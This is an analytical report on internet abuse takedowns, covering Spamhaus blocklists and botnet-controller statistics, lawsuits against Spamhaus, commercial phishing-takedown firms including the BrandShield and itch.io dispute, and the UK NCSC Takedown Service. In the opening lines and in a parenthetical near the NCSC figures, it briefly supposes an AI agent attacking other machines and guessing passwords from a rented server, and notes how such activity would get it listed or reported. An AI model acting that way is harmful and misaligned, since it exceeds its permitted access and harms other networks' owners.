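URLhaus requires malware, but the SBL also covers password guessing, vulnerability scanning and other attempts to break into computers. An AI agent that attacked other machines from a rented server could therefore get the server's address listed, if somebody traced the attacks to it.

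Spamhaus says in *Botnet Controller List (BCL)* that the list contains only servers that criminals run solely to control infected machines. A network can therefore block all traffic to a listed address with little risk to anyone else. The list excludes hacked web servers that also work as controllers, but Spamhaus Technology sells a version that includes them.

DROP goes further by listing whole ranges of IP addresses that Spamhaus considers hostile. Spamhaus provides the list for free because it considers these ranges so dangerous, and especially recommends it to the largest carriers. Roller Network's *Spamhaus Don't Route Or Peer (DROP) List* (2013) states a rule typical of DROP users, which bars the company's network from exchanging traffic with any listed range. A companion list, ASN-DROP, covers entire networks.

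In April 2024 Spamhaus merged DROP with EDROP, a second list made up of address ranges that legitimate networks had passed on to criminals. Spamhaus's FAQ states that DROP excludes any range a legitimate network has passed on to somebody else, even a confirmed spammer, which would protect ordinary hosting companies with a bad customer. That statement seems to be out of date, and a host that leases out its address ranges shouldn't rely on it.

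### Removal

Only the network's owner or hosting company can ask Spamhaus to take an address off its SBL blocklist, and it has to explain how it dealt with the abuse. For a spammer with a dedicated server, Spamhaus suggests that the host disconnect the machine, delete the DNS records it hosts for the customer, refuse the customer's mail and correct the public register of addresses. In a listing notice for a range of 2,048 addresses, which the affected company posted in *Working with Spamhaus*, Spamhaus promises that it will normally remove the entry "without delay" once the abuse has stopped.

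Only Spamhaus can decide to remove a listing, and it does so for free. It warns that anyone who offers removal for a fee is running a scam. An IP range leaves DROP when Spamhaus deletes the matching SBL entry, and Spamhaus also reviews DROP daily.

A host can stay on the list because it didn't reply to Spamhaus. The operator who complained in the 2023 NANOG discussion believed that the people responsible had removed the reported content but never replied to Spamhaus, which then assumed they had done nothing. The policy makes the network responsible for reporting that it has fixed the problem. The operator also said that the content usually moves to another provider.

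### Controllers by network

Spamhaus also applies a milder kind of pressure by publicly naming the networks with the most botnet controllers. Its *Botnet Threat Update July to December 2025* (January 2026) and *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (July 2026) show that the total number of botnet controllers rose from 17,258 in the first half of 2025 to 21,425 in the second, then fell by 30% to 14,952 in the first half of 2026.

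Both editions rank networks by the number of controllers that Spamhaus newly observed during the six months and, separately, by the number of active controllers. The table gives the figures for the first half of 2025, the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, in that order.

| Network | Newly observed | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1,291 → 1,502 → 588 | 277 → 150 → 71 |
| DigitalOcean | 539 → 1,428 → 1,017 | 135 → 175 → 77 |
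| Tencent | 774 → 879 → 302 | 213 → 97 → 35 |
| Amazon | 502 → 543 → 335 | 74 → 42 → 41 |
| Contabo | 215 → 346 → 374 | 43 → 85 → 14 |
| Huawei | 365 → 250 → below 155 | 72 → 17 → below 14 |

In the second half of 2025, active controllers fell by between 41% and 76% at Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Amazon and Google. Spamhaus was finding more new controllers at Alibaba, Tencent and Amazon over the same period, so those three were probably removing them faster. Spamhaus credited their abuse desks but offered no evidence that its listings were the reason. The hosts' own priorities and police pressure could have contributed.

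In the Spamhaus commentary *Botnet Spotlight*, Arnold (2026) expected the criminals to move rather than give up, and named Contabo, DigitalOcean and ColoCrossing as likely destinations. This prediction was mostly wrong, as the number of active botnet controllers fell sharply at all three over the next six months, and the number of new ones rose only at Contabo, by 8%.

The newly observed count gives some indication of how well a host checks new customers, because criminals often sign up with false details. As Spamhaus (2026) acknowledges, it doesn't show how quickly a host responds to reports. The active count is a better measure of response speed, but neither count is adjusted for the host's size, and DigitalOcean, which leads both rankings, is a very large cloud provider.

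Dividing active controllers by new ones removes some of the effect of a provider's size. In the first half of 2026, DigitalOcean had 77 active controllers and 1,017 new ones, a ratio of about 8%. The much less well-known Vpsdedicated.net had 42 active controllers but did not make the ranking for new ones, where the lowest entry was 155. Its ratio was therefore at least 27%, which suggests much slower removal. The comparison is rough because some active controllers may date from an earlier period.

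The totals also depend on which software criminals use and whether Spamhaus can recognise it. The number of controllers running Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing a company's defences that criminals often misuse, fell from 3,451 to 1,110, which accounts for more than a third of the total decline in 2026. Spamhaus couldn't say whether police action or a change of tools was responsible, so the drop is weak evidence that hosting companies in general improved.

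The commentary in the reports needs checking against the tables. The 2026 edition says the United States has had the most controllers for six periods in a row, but the previous edition ranked China first until mid-2025. The 2026 edition also calls the host Cloudzy a new entry in the ranking of networks with newly observed controllers, though it had shared twentieth place six months earlier.

### Complaints and lawsuits

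The most obvious objection to escalation is that it deliberately harms people who did nothing wrong. In *botnet controllers*, a discussion on a European anti-abuse mailing list, a critic described a hosting company that had to refund customers after a listing and lost more than €7,000. This is one side's account, but escalation is meant to cause this kind of loss.

In *williams spamhaus blacklist* (netadm, 2003), an internet provider complained that Spamhaus had blocked its entire network because of two customers it was already trying to remove. Spamhaus's founder, Steve Linford, had written that the SBL did not "block whole ISPs". Spamhaus's current policy at least states openly that the SBL may do so.

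Critics also object that a private organisation has this much power and no court supervises it. In the best-known lawsuit against it, e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus in 2006 for defamation and for interfering with e360's business. Spamhaus disputed the court's jurisdiction and then stopped defending itself, so the court ruled for e360 by default and awarded it $11,715,000.

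In 2007 an appeal court upheld e360's default judgment against Spamhaus but set aside the damages and an injunction (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007). At the next hearing, e360 claimed well over $100 million and won $27,002. The appeal court then reduced the award to $3 because e360 had calculated lost revenue instead of lost profit (Judge Hamilton, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, 2011).

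Spamhaus (2011) called this a victory and blamed the original judgment on a blunder by its first law firm. It also accused e360 of sending millions of spam messages, many through hijacked computers. But because Spamhaus had defaulted, the courts never decided whether e360 belonged on the list. The lower court did find that the listing had ended e360's contracts with three customers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This finding supports Spamhaus's critics and explains why hosts take its emails seriously.

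Spamhaus lost a later case over its domain list, when a federal court in Nebraska found that it had defamed DatabaseUSA, a marketing data company, by wrongfully listing it since 2017. DatabaseUSA asked for $1 in damages, according to MediaPost's *DatabaseUSA Wins Case Against The Spamhaus Project*. Damages this small are unlikely to make Spamhaus more cautious.

Anyone who wants to sue Spamhaus also has to find the right country. In 2006 Spamhaus told e360 to bring its case in Britain. The critic on the European mailing list claimed that Spamhaus moved its headquarters to Andorra right after one of the host's suppliers took legal action in Britain, and that suing it now requires a law firm active in Andorra.

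Spamhaus replies that it isn't a law enforcement agency and that courts and police are usually too slow to stop internet abuse. It follows published policies that its users accept, and any network that wants to exchange mail with those users has to enforce rules against abuse. In the e360 case, the appeal court said that Spamhaus only publishes a list and that internet providers decide to block mail with it.

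This is a good answer to a mail provider, which can stop using the list whenever it likes, but a poor one to the florist, who didn't choose the list, can't request removal and may not have known that the host had a criminal customer. Spamhaus writes the rules, applies them and decides appeals. If escalations are as rare as Stith says, an outside reviewer could check every one without slowing ordinary listings.

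Mistaken listings seem to be less of a problem. In August 2025 the servers of the NANOG mailing list appeared on CSS, a list that Spamhaus compiles automatically. Levine (2025), in *FYI*, a post to the mailing list, was surprised because he considered the error rate quite low and hadn't seen such a false alarm for some time. This is one expert's impression rather than a measurement. Even a low error rate would not resolve the complaint about bystanders, because Spamhaus lists them on purpose.

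### Hosts with little to lose

The pressure works on a hosting company with many small customers who send mail and can easily switch hosts, but it is weaker against the largest providers. A mail provider that refused all mail from Amazon's network would soon get complaints from its own users, so Spamhaus can hardly threaten to list the entire network.

Even listing a large range of addresses may not end the abuse. Stith described a range of 1,024 addresses on the network of KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, that hosted thousands of scam domains. After Spamhaus listed the range, criminals kept setting up new domains there. Spamhaus then automatically listed any new domain that matched the earlier pattern, which protected users of its lists but left the sites online.

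A listing also puts little pressure on a host whose customers don't need to send mail, such as those running botnet controllers or phishing pages that victims reach through text messages. For a bulletproof host, which knowingly shelters criminal customers from complaints, a listing may even attract business.

Stith's main example was RDP.monster, which rented out servers and let customers register anonymously. Its network was registered in the name of a front man in Belgium. Spamhaus listed its addresses and pressed the carriers that connected it to the internet. The operators then made a mistake that revealed that a French company, Stellar Group, was behind it. Stellar obtained a new network number and leased a new block of 256 addresses, but Spamhaus now knew the owner and could list the block preventively. The listings made business harder for Stellar but didn't shut it down.

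DROP should hurt such hosts more than the SBL does, because it can cut off all their traffic. In January 2026 Spamhaus reported that five networks it considered bulletproof were on its DROP lists. Together they had 1,533 newly observed controllers in the second half of 2025. Four of them had a total of 1,150 in the next six months, so the group's total fell by at most a quarter, compared with 30% across all networks. The listings didn't drive the criminals away, though the controllers may have reached fewer victims, which these figures don't measure.

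Closing a bulletproof host usually takes someone who can seize its machines or cut its connection. In November 2025, Dutch police took down CrazyRDP, a major bulletproof host with servers in the Netherlands. Its front company, cheapy.host, had 279 newly observed controllers in the second half of 2025. Arnold noted that other bulletproof hosts could take its place, most of them physically located in Western countries.

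## Brand-protection firms and the removal of phishing sites

Unlike Spamhaus, which decides for itself which addresses to list, commercial takedown firms work for paying clients, usually banks, shops and other well-known brands. They find imitations of a client's website and get them removed. The client wants a phishing page gone before its customers enter their passwords, and it rarely has the staff to chase foreign hosting companies at all hours.

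Netcraft, one of the best-known firms, says it has been removing phishing sites for more than 21 years, and it also works for the British government. Other firms include Axur, BrandShield and PhishLabs, which now belongs to the security company Fortra. The security researcher Richard Clayton wrote in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that takedown firms were mostly offshoots of brand-protection companies. These companies may pursue any unauthorised use of a client's name or logo, so the same firm might act against both a fake login page and a fan page.

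### From a suspicious link to a removed page

A brand-protection firm first has to find the imitations of its client. Netcraft's *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* (2026) recommends looking for domain names that resemble the client's and searching advertisements, social media, text messages and the suspicious emails that customers forward. Searching domain names alone would miss many scams, because 70% of phishing scams don't have the imitated company's name in the domain, and 18% don't have it in the page's code either, Axur (2025) reports. Axur's software analyses 16 million links on an average day and passes about a million of them to an AI model. In 2025 it found about 70,000 phishing pages this way.

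Next the firm collects evidence to convince the hosting company. A criminal might hack the florist's website and add a copy of a bank's login page that appears only to visitors on a British mobile network. An analyst at the hosting company who opened the link on an office computer would see nothing wrong and close the ticket. Netcraft says in *Domain Takedown Service* that it views such pages through more than 250 proxies, machines around the world that relay its connection, and tells the hosting company who can see the page. The report may also include timestamped screenshots, the page's code and the address where it sends stolen passwords.

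The firm can then immediately submit the link to browser blocklists such as Google Safe Browsing. To get the page removed, it would write to the florist's hosting company, or to the registrar if the criminal had registered a domain that resembled the bank's. According to Netcraft's guide, the quickest argument is usually that the page breaks the provider's terms of service. A copyright notice can work against copied logos and text. The international dispute procedure for domain names takes several weeks, which is too long to prevent the damage a phishing site does.

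Many providers take reports through public web forms, and Axur complains that some of these use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated software. The puzzles reduce junk reports but also delay firms that need to report phishing automatically at night and at weekends. Axur prefers registrars such as GoDaddy and Namecheap, which accept reports directly from other companies' software. Netcraft says 75% of its takedowns go through direct software connections like these or through dedicated contacts, and so avoid the ordinary abuse queue.

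If nobody acts, the firm can repeat the request or send it to another company, such as the registrar. Once the page is gone, the firm has to keep checking, because many criminals have spare domains ready. Somebody also needs to tell the blocklist operators that the florist's site is clean, or browsers may keep warning customers away from it.

### Phishing pages without a paying victim

A takedown firm has little commercial reason to pursue a page that imitates another firm's client. Clayton and Tyler Moore, then both at the University of Cambridge, measured the effect in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008). They analysed six months of phishing links from several sources, including two takedown firms that shared their lists with the researchers but not with each other.

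Each of the two firms had about 50 to 100 banks as clients. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the firm contracted to remove them. In many of these cases, the other firm knew about the page but had no reason to act.

When the responsible firm never learned of a page, the page stayed online about five days longer. When the firm learned of it later than somebody else did, the average delay was two days. This helped to explain why the firms said they removed phishing sites within hours, while the researchers had measured average lifetimes of several days. Both could be right, because a firm can only time the removal of pages it knows about.

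Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of data sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. Virus Bulletin's *Researchers urge anti-phishing companies to share data* (2008) reported this as more than $300 million "lost annually", a stronger claim. Clayton called the underlying model "rough and ready", but the figure covered only two firms' lists, and several more firms were in the business.

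Phishing pages that no firm was paid to remove also disappeared eventually. Clayton was puzzled by this and guessed that other people had reported them directly to internet providers. Volunteers and non-profits may therefore get some of these pages removed, but more slowly than paid firms do.

The 2008 study looked at banks that had hired firms to remove phishing sites. When a fake investment site imitates no existing company, there may be nobody to hire such a firm. *ReDence* (2026) describes a system for detecting many kinds of online scam. Its developers reported 4,042 malicious sites to the sites' hosting providers and to four services that block dangerous sites. The share offline rose from 17.7% to 41.3% in a week, though the developers warn that they can't attribute all of the increase to their reports.

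Providers confirmed that the reports contributed to 583 takedowns, and 82% of those sites were running scams other than stealing login details. This fits the idea that such scams have no one to pursue them, although *ReDence* doesn't establish how many of the sites imitated a takedown firm's client. Nearly three in five of all reported sites were still online after a week.

Differences in companies' budgets don't fully explain how quickly phishing is detected. Lim and colleagues found that the median time from a domain's registration to its detection was 1.4 days for phishing that imitated the US Postal Service, 52.5 days for Facebook and 440.4 days for Microsoft, which can easily afford takedown firms. Microsoft's figure may be high partly because some of the phishing pages were on older, hacked websites.

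### The argument over sharing lists

Moore and Clayton suggested that the firms send one another their unchecked lists of phishing links, so that each could pick out and remove the pages that imitated its own clients.

Eric Olson, a vice president of the takedown firm Cyveillance, objected that finding phishing pages takes expensive technology and staff. He argued that if the best firms had to give their discoveries to weaker competitors, they would put their money into other products, and banks would be left with the least competent firms.

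In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore answered with a plan for a members' club in which firms that received more than they gave would pay a finder's fee. He used an example with two firms, A and B, each protecting one bank against 500 phishing pages:

| Pages imitating | Firm with the contract finds | The other firm finds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's bank | 400 | the remaining 100 |
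| Firm B's bank | 300 | the remaining 200 |

Without sharing, nobody tries to remove 300 of the 1,000 pages. Sharing lets the firms pursue all 1,000. Firm B gains 200 pages and contributes 100, so it pays Firm A a fee for the 100-page difference.

A member could try to avoid the fee by copying a link from the common list and claiming to have found it independently. Moore proposed catching cheats with fake links that appeared only on that list. One reader pointed out that a dishonest firm might also create phishing pages to collect fees for finding them. A representative of PhishLabs replied that criminals already created plenty of these pages and that no firm would risk its business by doing so.

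The PhishLabs representative pointed out that takedown firms often received spam samples from internet providers under contracts that forbade them to pass on the links. A large enough finder's fee would address Olson's complaint about wasted investment, but the firms would still be bound by these contracts. The club would probably have had to start with pages that the firms had found themselves.

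Evidence of what has changed since then is patchy. Netcraft says that as soon as it confirms a phishing site, it sends the details to all major browsers and security companies. Such sharing protects people whichever firm their bank employs. The APWG, which Moore suggested as the club's organiser, was already passing reports from the public to takedown firms and banks in 2008.

But blocking a page for other firms' clients is different from helping a competitor remove it. Netcraft still advertises the data it uses to find phishing as proprietary, and nobody seems to have publicly repeated the 2008 comparison. In the neighbouring market for threat intelligence, Bouwman and colleagues found almost no overlap between two leading vendors' data in 2020. Takedown firms probably still keep much of what they find to themselves, though nobody outside the industry can say how much.

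### Thirty-three minutes from when?

A takedown time depends on when measurement starts and stops. Suppose a criminal registers a domain at 9:00 on Monday and sends the first text messages at 9:00 on Wednesday. A takedown firm finds the phishing page at 12:00 that day and reports it at 12:20. The host removes it at 12:53, but the criminal moves it to another host, where it stays up until 9:00 on Thursday.

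| Clock starts | Clock stops | Takedown time |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the host | First outage | 33 minutes |
| Detection | First outage | 53 minutes |
| First text message | First outage | 3 hours 53 minutes |
| Detection | Last outage | 21 hours |
| First text message | Last outage | 24 hours |
| Registration | Last outage | 3 days |

All six figures are correct. The bank's customers would care most about the 24 hours, but the takedown firm may not know when the first message went out.

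Netcraft advertises a takedown time of 33 minutes for phishing sites. It calls this an average in one place and a median in another, and doesn't specify on its service page when the clock starts or stops. In its guide, Netcraft warns that the time to the first outage "can look fast" while an attack continues elsewhere, and recommends the time to the last outage as a better measure. If the 33 minutes refers to the first outage, Netcraft is advertising the measure it considers less reliable.

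Axur gives a median uptime of 9.76 hours for 2025, almost 18 times as long. Axur doesn't define its starting point either, so the two figures may measure different things and don't show that Axur is slower. Axur also reports a takedown success rate of 98.79%, although it removed about 44,000 of the 70,000 phishing pages it detected (63%). The higher percentage presumably covers only the pages that Axur tried to remove.

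Netcraft's claim about volume is similarly hard to check. It says it takes down 33% of global phishing attacks, but nobody knows the total, and Netcraft doesn't say which figure it used. Its guide cites the APWG's count of 1,003,924 attacks in the first quarter of 2025 and another organisation's count of more than 1.3 million between May and July. 33% would be about 331,000 attacks on the first count and at least 429,000 on the second.

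Independent researchers have generally reported longer times, but for different sites. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) followed links that people had publicly posted as phishing, and found that 39% were still active after a day and 31% after a week. The median removal time was 403 minutes if an organisation replied to the post and 1,172 minutes if none did. The replies may have sped up removal, or organisations may have replied more often about sites that were easy to remove. The study covered public posts rather than a professional firm's reports, so it provides little evidence of how well a paid service performs.

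A small experiment in *INFERMAL* (2025) found much faster removal. The researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars, and those domains stayed up for a mean of 70 minutes. Comparable domains they didn't report stayed up for a mean of 61 minutes. Some domains in each group lasted 17 hours or more.

The researchers' reports evidently made little difference. They suggest this may be because registrars already subscribe to good abuse feeds or because other people were reporting the same domains. Takedown firms could well be among those people, so the experiment doesn't show that their work is useless. It also shows how easily a firm can take credit for a removal that was about to happen anyway. If a domain would have gone offline within an hour, a report in its first few minutes will look like a quick success, and none of the advertised figures accounts for this.

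### How a fan page took down itch.io

Firms that send many reports will sometimes be wrong. Netcraft claims a false positive rate of 0.02% and says it has taken down more than 25 million phishing domains. Netcraft doesn't say what the rate is a percentage of, but if it applied to all those takedowns, about 5,000 of them would have been mistakes.

The best-documented recent dispute involves BrandShield and itch.io, where independent developers sell their video games. The marketplace had more than 200,000 games in 2024. One user made a fan page for Funko Fusion, a game based on the toy company Funko's figurines. According to itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, the page contained screenshots and links to the official site. BrandShield was protecting Funko's brand, and its software flagged the page.

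Corcoran said that BrandShield then separately reported the page for "fraud and phishing" to itch.io's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname. He removed the page, disabled the user's account and told both companies that he had done so. Kerr's *Itch.io taken down by collectible maker Funko and AI tool Brand Shield* (2024) reports that Linode closed the case, but Corcoran heard nothing from iwantmyname.

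About five days later, on the night of 8 December, the whole domain stopped working. Corcoran saw in the registrar's control panel that it was on hold and guessed that an automated system had placed the hold because nobody had closed the ticket. TechPowerUp put the outage at around eight hours, and the domain was back by 7 a.m. US Eastern time. The website itself kept running, and anyone who knew its IP address could still reach it, as Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* points out.

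In Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024), Funko says that the page imitated the game's official website and that it never asked for the whole platform to be removed. BrandShield says that it asked for only one link to be removed and that the service providers chose to take down the website. Corcoran called BrandShield the "malicious actor" and thought it had made a more serious accusation to get faster action than a copyright notice would have brought.

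The registrar blamed its customer, saying it had restored the domain "after the registrant finally responded to our notice", according to PinkNews' *says it was shut down by Funko* (2024). Corcoran said he had replied days earlier. The registrar's owner later told him the reply had never arrived, according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*.

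Even if the email was lost, the registrar could have opened the reported link before disabling the domain and seen that the page was gone. It also apparently sent no final warning. M3AAWG's procedure of notifying the customer and waiting for a repair does little good if nobody checks whether the customer has made it.

BrandShield's responsibility depends mainly on what it wrote in its report. Its public statement called the page an "infringement" and an "abuse", but that doesn't show whether it had reported the page as phishing. If Corcoran's account is right, the report was seriously misleading, since a fan page that links to the official game and doesn't ask for a password is not phishing. BrandShield would have had an obvious motive to report phishing, because providers treat it as urgent.

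Accounts differ on AI's role in the takedown of Itch.io's domain. OECD's *AI Error Causes Itch.io Domain Takedown* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the harm to a malfunctioning AI system. BrandShield said in Gizmodo's *Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked* that its AI had correctly identified infringing content, and its chief executive said that security staff and lawyers decide how to act on such findings. If so, people at BrandShield approved the report and share responsibility for its contents.

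The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2026) compares suspending a domain to "damming a river to catch a few fish". In itch.io's case, Corcoran had deleted the page days before the suspension.

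## Government takedown services

A bank can hire a takedown firm, but when a fake online shop uses an invented brand, there is no brand owner to hire one on behalf of the shoppers who lose money. The British government has paid for some of this work since June 2016. Netcraft runs the Takedown Service for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security. The service is part of the Active Cyber Defence programme, which aims to protect most people in the UK from common, high-volume attacks.

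### What the service pursues

The service targets anything malicious hosted in the UK, whichever brand it imitates. Abroad, it concentrates on sites that imitate British public bodies, such as the tax authority or the National Health Service, and on other attacks that the NCSC thinks do the most harm to the UK. For example, according to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report for 2019, the service pursues skimmers (code that copies card details at an online checkout) on foreign shops that take payment in pounds.

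The government's takedown service mostly asks for removal. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report for 2022 describes it as finding malicious sites and notifying the host or owner. The recipient can refuse. The service once complained to Coinhive about people who had planted Coinhive's code on hacked sites to mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. Coinhive's support desk suggested deleting the code, and the NCSC found no evidence that Coinhive ever acted against an account holder.

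Namecheap, a large registrar and host, was more cooperative. In January 2021 it hosted nearly 70% of the phishing that imitated the UK government. The NCSC sent Namecheap statistics on the number of campaigns and how long they stayed up. Namecheap agreed to help and provided routes for escalating urgent reports. By April the median lifetime of these campaigns on its network had fallen from 66 hours to under two, according to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report for 2021. The NCSC wasn't solely responsible for the drop, because Namecheap was already changing its abuse procedures, and phishers moved to other hosts during the year. Still, a host probably takes a government agency with data on hundreds of campaigns more seriously than a victim reporting a single link.

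### Seven million reports from the public

Anyone can forward a suspicious email to the NCSC's Suspicious Email Reporting Service, which sends it to Netcraft. Netcraft analyses the links and tries to get the malicious ones removed. Mobile users can forward suspicious text messages to 7726. Links from participating networks led to 4,350 further campaign takedowns in 2021.

In 2022 the public sent 7.1 million reports, about a third more than the year before. But the number of malicious links removed as a result fell from 82,000 to 72,000, which was about one for every hundred reports in 2022. The NCSC said that Netcraft had usually found the site already, and that people were probably reporting the same attacks more often. Reports added especially little for government brands, which Netcraft was already searching for.

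The reports are more useful for attacks on brands that the service doesn't monitor closely. The NCSC can also send the reported links to other takedown providers it has vetted, under data-sharing agreements. This partly resolves the old argument over whether takedown firms should share their lists, because the links come from the public and no firm has to give up its own discoveries.

### Why the yearly totals jump

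The NCSC counts both individual links and campaigns, which are groups of links that belong to the same attack.

| Year | Links taken down | Campaigns taken down |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 192,256 | 51,569 |
| 2019 | 217,173 | 45,603 |
| 2020 | 1,448,214 | 700,595 |
| 2021 | 3.1 million | 2.7 million |
| 2022 | 2.4 million | 1.8 million |

The 15-fold rise in the service's campaign count in 2020 reflects its wider scope rather than an equal rise in campaigns against British internet users. The service started pursuing fake shops and investment scams that April, and in November it added the mail servers behind extortion emails, whose senders claim to have compromising material about the recipient and demand cryptocurrency.

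In 2021 these mail servers made up 1.87 million of the 2.7 million campaigns. The networks with the most servers belonged to telephone and internet access companies, led by Bharti Airtel in India, so many of the "servers" may have been ordinary customers' infected machines. Each one counts as one campaign in the total, the same as a phishing campaign with dozens of links.

The fall in 2022 is just as misleading. Almost all of it came from extortion mail servers and investment scams. All the other categories together accounted for about 273,000 campaigns in 2021 and 277,000 in 2022. Even that comparison isn't clean, because the NCSC kept changing what it pursued. It dropped technical support scams in October 2021 after establishing that Microsoft was acting against them. In August 2022 it set up honeypots and began reporting machines that tried to guess passwords, which added almost 41,000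 takedowns by December. (A rented server can end up in this category without hosting any malware, so the service could report an AI agent that was guessing passwords.)

The reports also contain at least one apparent mistake. In one table, the NCSC lists 607,723 investment scam campaigns for 2021, but elsewhere it says there were 607,723 links in 319,365 campaigns. If the second version is right, the 2021 total is too high by about 288,000 campaigns.

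### From one hour to several weeks

The median lifetimes are more informative, as long as they cover the same kind of attack each year. The first two rows below cover attacks worldwide, and the others cover only attacks hosted in the UK.

| Median hours online | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency investment scams | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Phishing that imitates the UK government | 13 | 15 | 21 | 14 | – |
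| Phishing | 9 | 12 | 14.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Card skimmers | 115 | 109 | – | 85 | 69 |
| Links used by malware ("malware infrastructure") | – | – | – | 82 | 48 |
| Botnet controllers listed by IP address | – | – | – | 223 | 200 |
| Fake shops | – | – | – | 1,113 | 414 |

Phishing hosted in the UK has the longest run of comparable figures. Its median lifetime rose for two years and then halved, so the service has improved only recently.

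The cryptocurrency scams are mostly pages with invented celebrity endorsements. Their one-hour median reflects Amazon's speed more than that of hosting companies in general. In 2021 Amazon hosted 77% of them and typically removed them in half an hour, while Google took 68 hours and Namecheap 72. Because Amazon hosted more than half of the pages, the overall median would have been low however slow the other companies were. Amazon had taken 19 hours the year before, and had probably since learned to recognise these near-identical pages automatically.

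Malware on hacked websites is harder to remove for good. The NCSC noticed that skimming code usually disappeared within a few hours but often came back. In 2019, 39% of the sites with skimmers or similar malicious scripts were reinfected with the same code. A host can quickly delete the script from an online shop, but the attacker can put it back if the shop's owner keeps the same weak password.

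Botnet controllers listed by IP address also stayed up for a long time, with a median of more than eight days in 2022. That figure is based on only 15 cases, so the small improvement since 2021 means little. There are far more cases involving remote access trojans, which let an intruder control a victim's computer. In 2021 the service took down 5,944 sets of servers and links connected with these trojans, up from 1,733, while the median lifetime rose from 39 to 106 hours. The NCSC attributes the higher number mainly to better detection. It may also explain part of the longer lifetimes, if the newly detected servers were on less cooperative networks.

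The median fake shop worldwide stayed up for 481 hours (20 days) in 2021. At Fibergrid, which hosted the most fake shops, the median was 30 days. A fake bank login page is obviously fraudulent, but a host can't easily tell by looking at a shop whether it will deliver what customers order.

Mail servers involved in phishing, malware, extortion and advance fee fraud (scams that ask for a payment up front) all had median takedown times of 24 to 26 hours from 2019 to 2022. It seems unlikely that hundreds of networks all took about a day to act each year. The service may treat a mail server as gone once it has sent nothing harmful for 24 hours. If so, many of these "takedowns" could be machines that stopped sending spam without anyone intervening. The reports don't explain how the service decides that a server has been taken down.

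A median also doesn't show how long the worst cases last. Phishing campaigns that imitated the UK government in 2021 lasted a median of 14 hours, but the mean was almost 140 hours, and a quarter of the campaigns lasted more than two days.

### Blocking sites that hosts leave online

The NCSC can protect people from a site without waiting for the host to remove it. Its Share and Defend service sends data on malicious sites to internet providers, including BT, Vodafone and TalkTalk. If a customer clicks on a link to a listed site, the provider's DNS filter blocks the domain lookup. The data comes from takedowns, public reports, security companies and Protective DNS, a similar filter that the NCSC provides to public bodies.

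Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts* (2025) dates the service to May 2024, while Computer Weekly's *NCSC and BT block a billion dangerous clicks* describes a quiet launch in 2025. Both report that it blocked almost a billion attempts to reach dangerous sites. Infosecurity Magazine also calls these attempts "early-stage cyber-attacks", which overstates what was blocked, because someone who clicks the same link five times could account for five attempts, and many people who reach a scam site recognise it and leave.

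The participating companies choose which sites to block based on their own assessment of the risk, Computer Weekly reported in 2026. They can therefore catch mistakes before they cut off a legitimate site, but one provider may block a fake shop that another provider's customers can still reach.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) claims 1.2 million takedowns for the NCSC over the past year, with more than half of phishing links removed within an hour. These are Netcraft's own figures, published to advertise its work as the NCSC's contractor.

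Official figures for 2025 are very similar. The NCSC's annual review for that year counted 1.2 million phishing campaigns removed, half of them within an hour, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks increase over 50% in past year, UK security agency says*. This is weak confirmation, because the NCSC presumably gets its numbers from Netcraft. The figure probably covers every type of attack, not just phishing, because it is about 21 times the 56,632 phishing campaigns the service took down in 2022. If so, the total has fallen by a third since 2022.

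If half of all phishing links now disappear within an hour, the service has become much faster than in 2021, when only a third of the campaigns that imitated the government were down within four hours. But neither source breaks the figure down by host or specifies when timing starts, and a large batch of easy removals at one host could account for much of the change, as a batch at Amazon did for investment scams. The NCSC published its next annual review in November 2026, but the technology trade association's summary, techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* (2026), gives no takedown figure.

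The NCSC has begun a second phase of the programme, Active Cyber Defence 2.0. As part of it, Netcraft runs a Proactive Notifications Service that looks for vulnerable systems across the UK internet and contacts their owners. The service is meant for organisations that haven't signed up for the NCSC's Early Warning alerts. It resembles Shadowserver's work more than a takedown service, since the goal is to get systems fixed before anyone breaks into them.

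The NCSC had already tried something similar in 2021, when the Takedown Service found 2,920 hacked Microsoft Exchange mail servers in the UK. The service wrote to standard addresses such as "postmaster" at each organisation and passed the server names to Early Warning. Cyber Shield, a newer five-year programme, will go further towards automated national defence. The NCSC will supply a platform and data, and private companies will build the tools.

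### What the government's money achieves

The strongest case for public funding is that it pays for takedowns no company would buy, such as the removal of about 100,000 fake shop campaigns in 2022. The service also removes phishing pages in the UK that target customers of foreign banks. The service can withdraw when somebody else takes responsibility, as it did in 2021 when Britain's financial regulator began paying for its own takedowns of fake investment firms.

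It is much harder to show that the service has reduced phishing. The NCSC and Netcraft both point out that the UK's share of the world's phishing fell from 5.3% in June 2016 to 1.7% in December 2022. Netcraft says its takedowns contributed to this, but the NCSC says it can't directly attribute the trend to the service.

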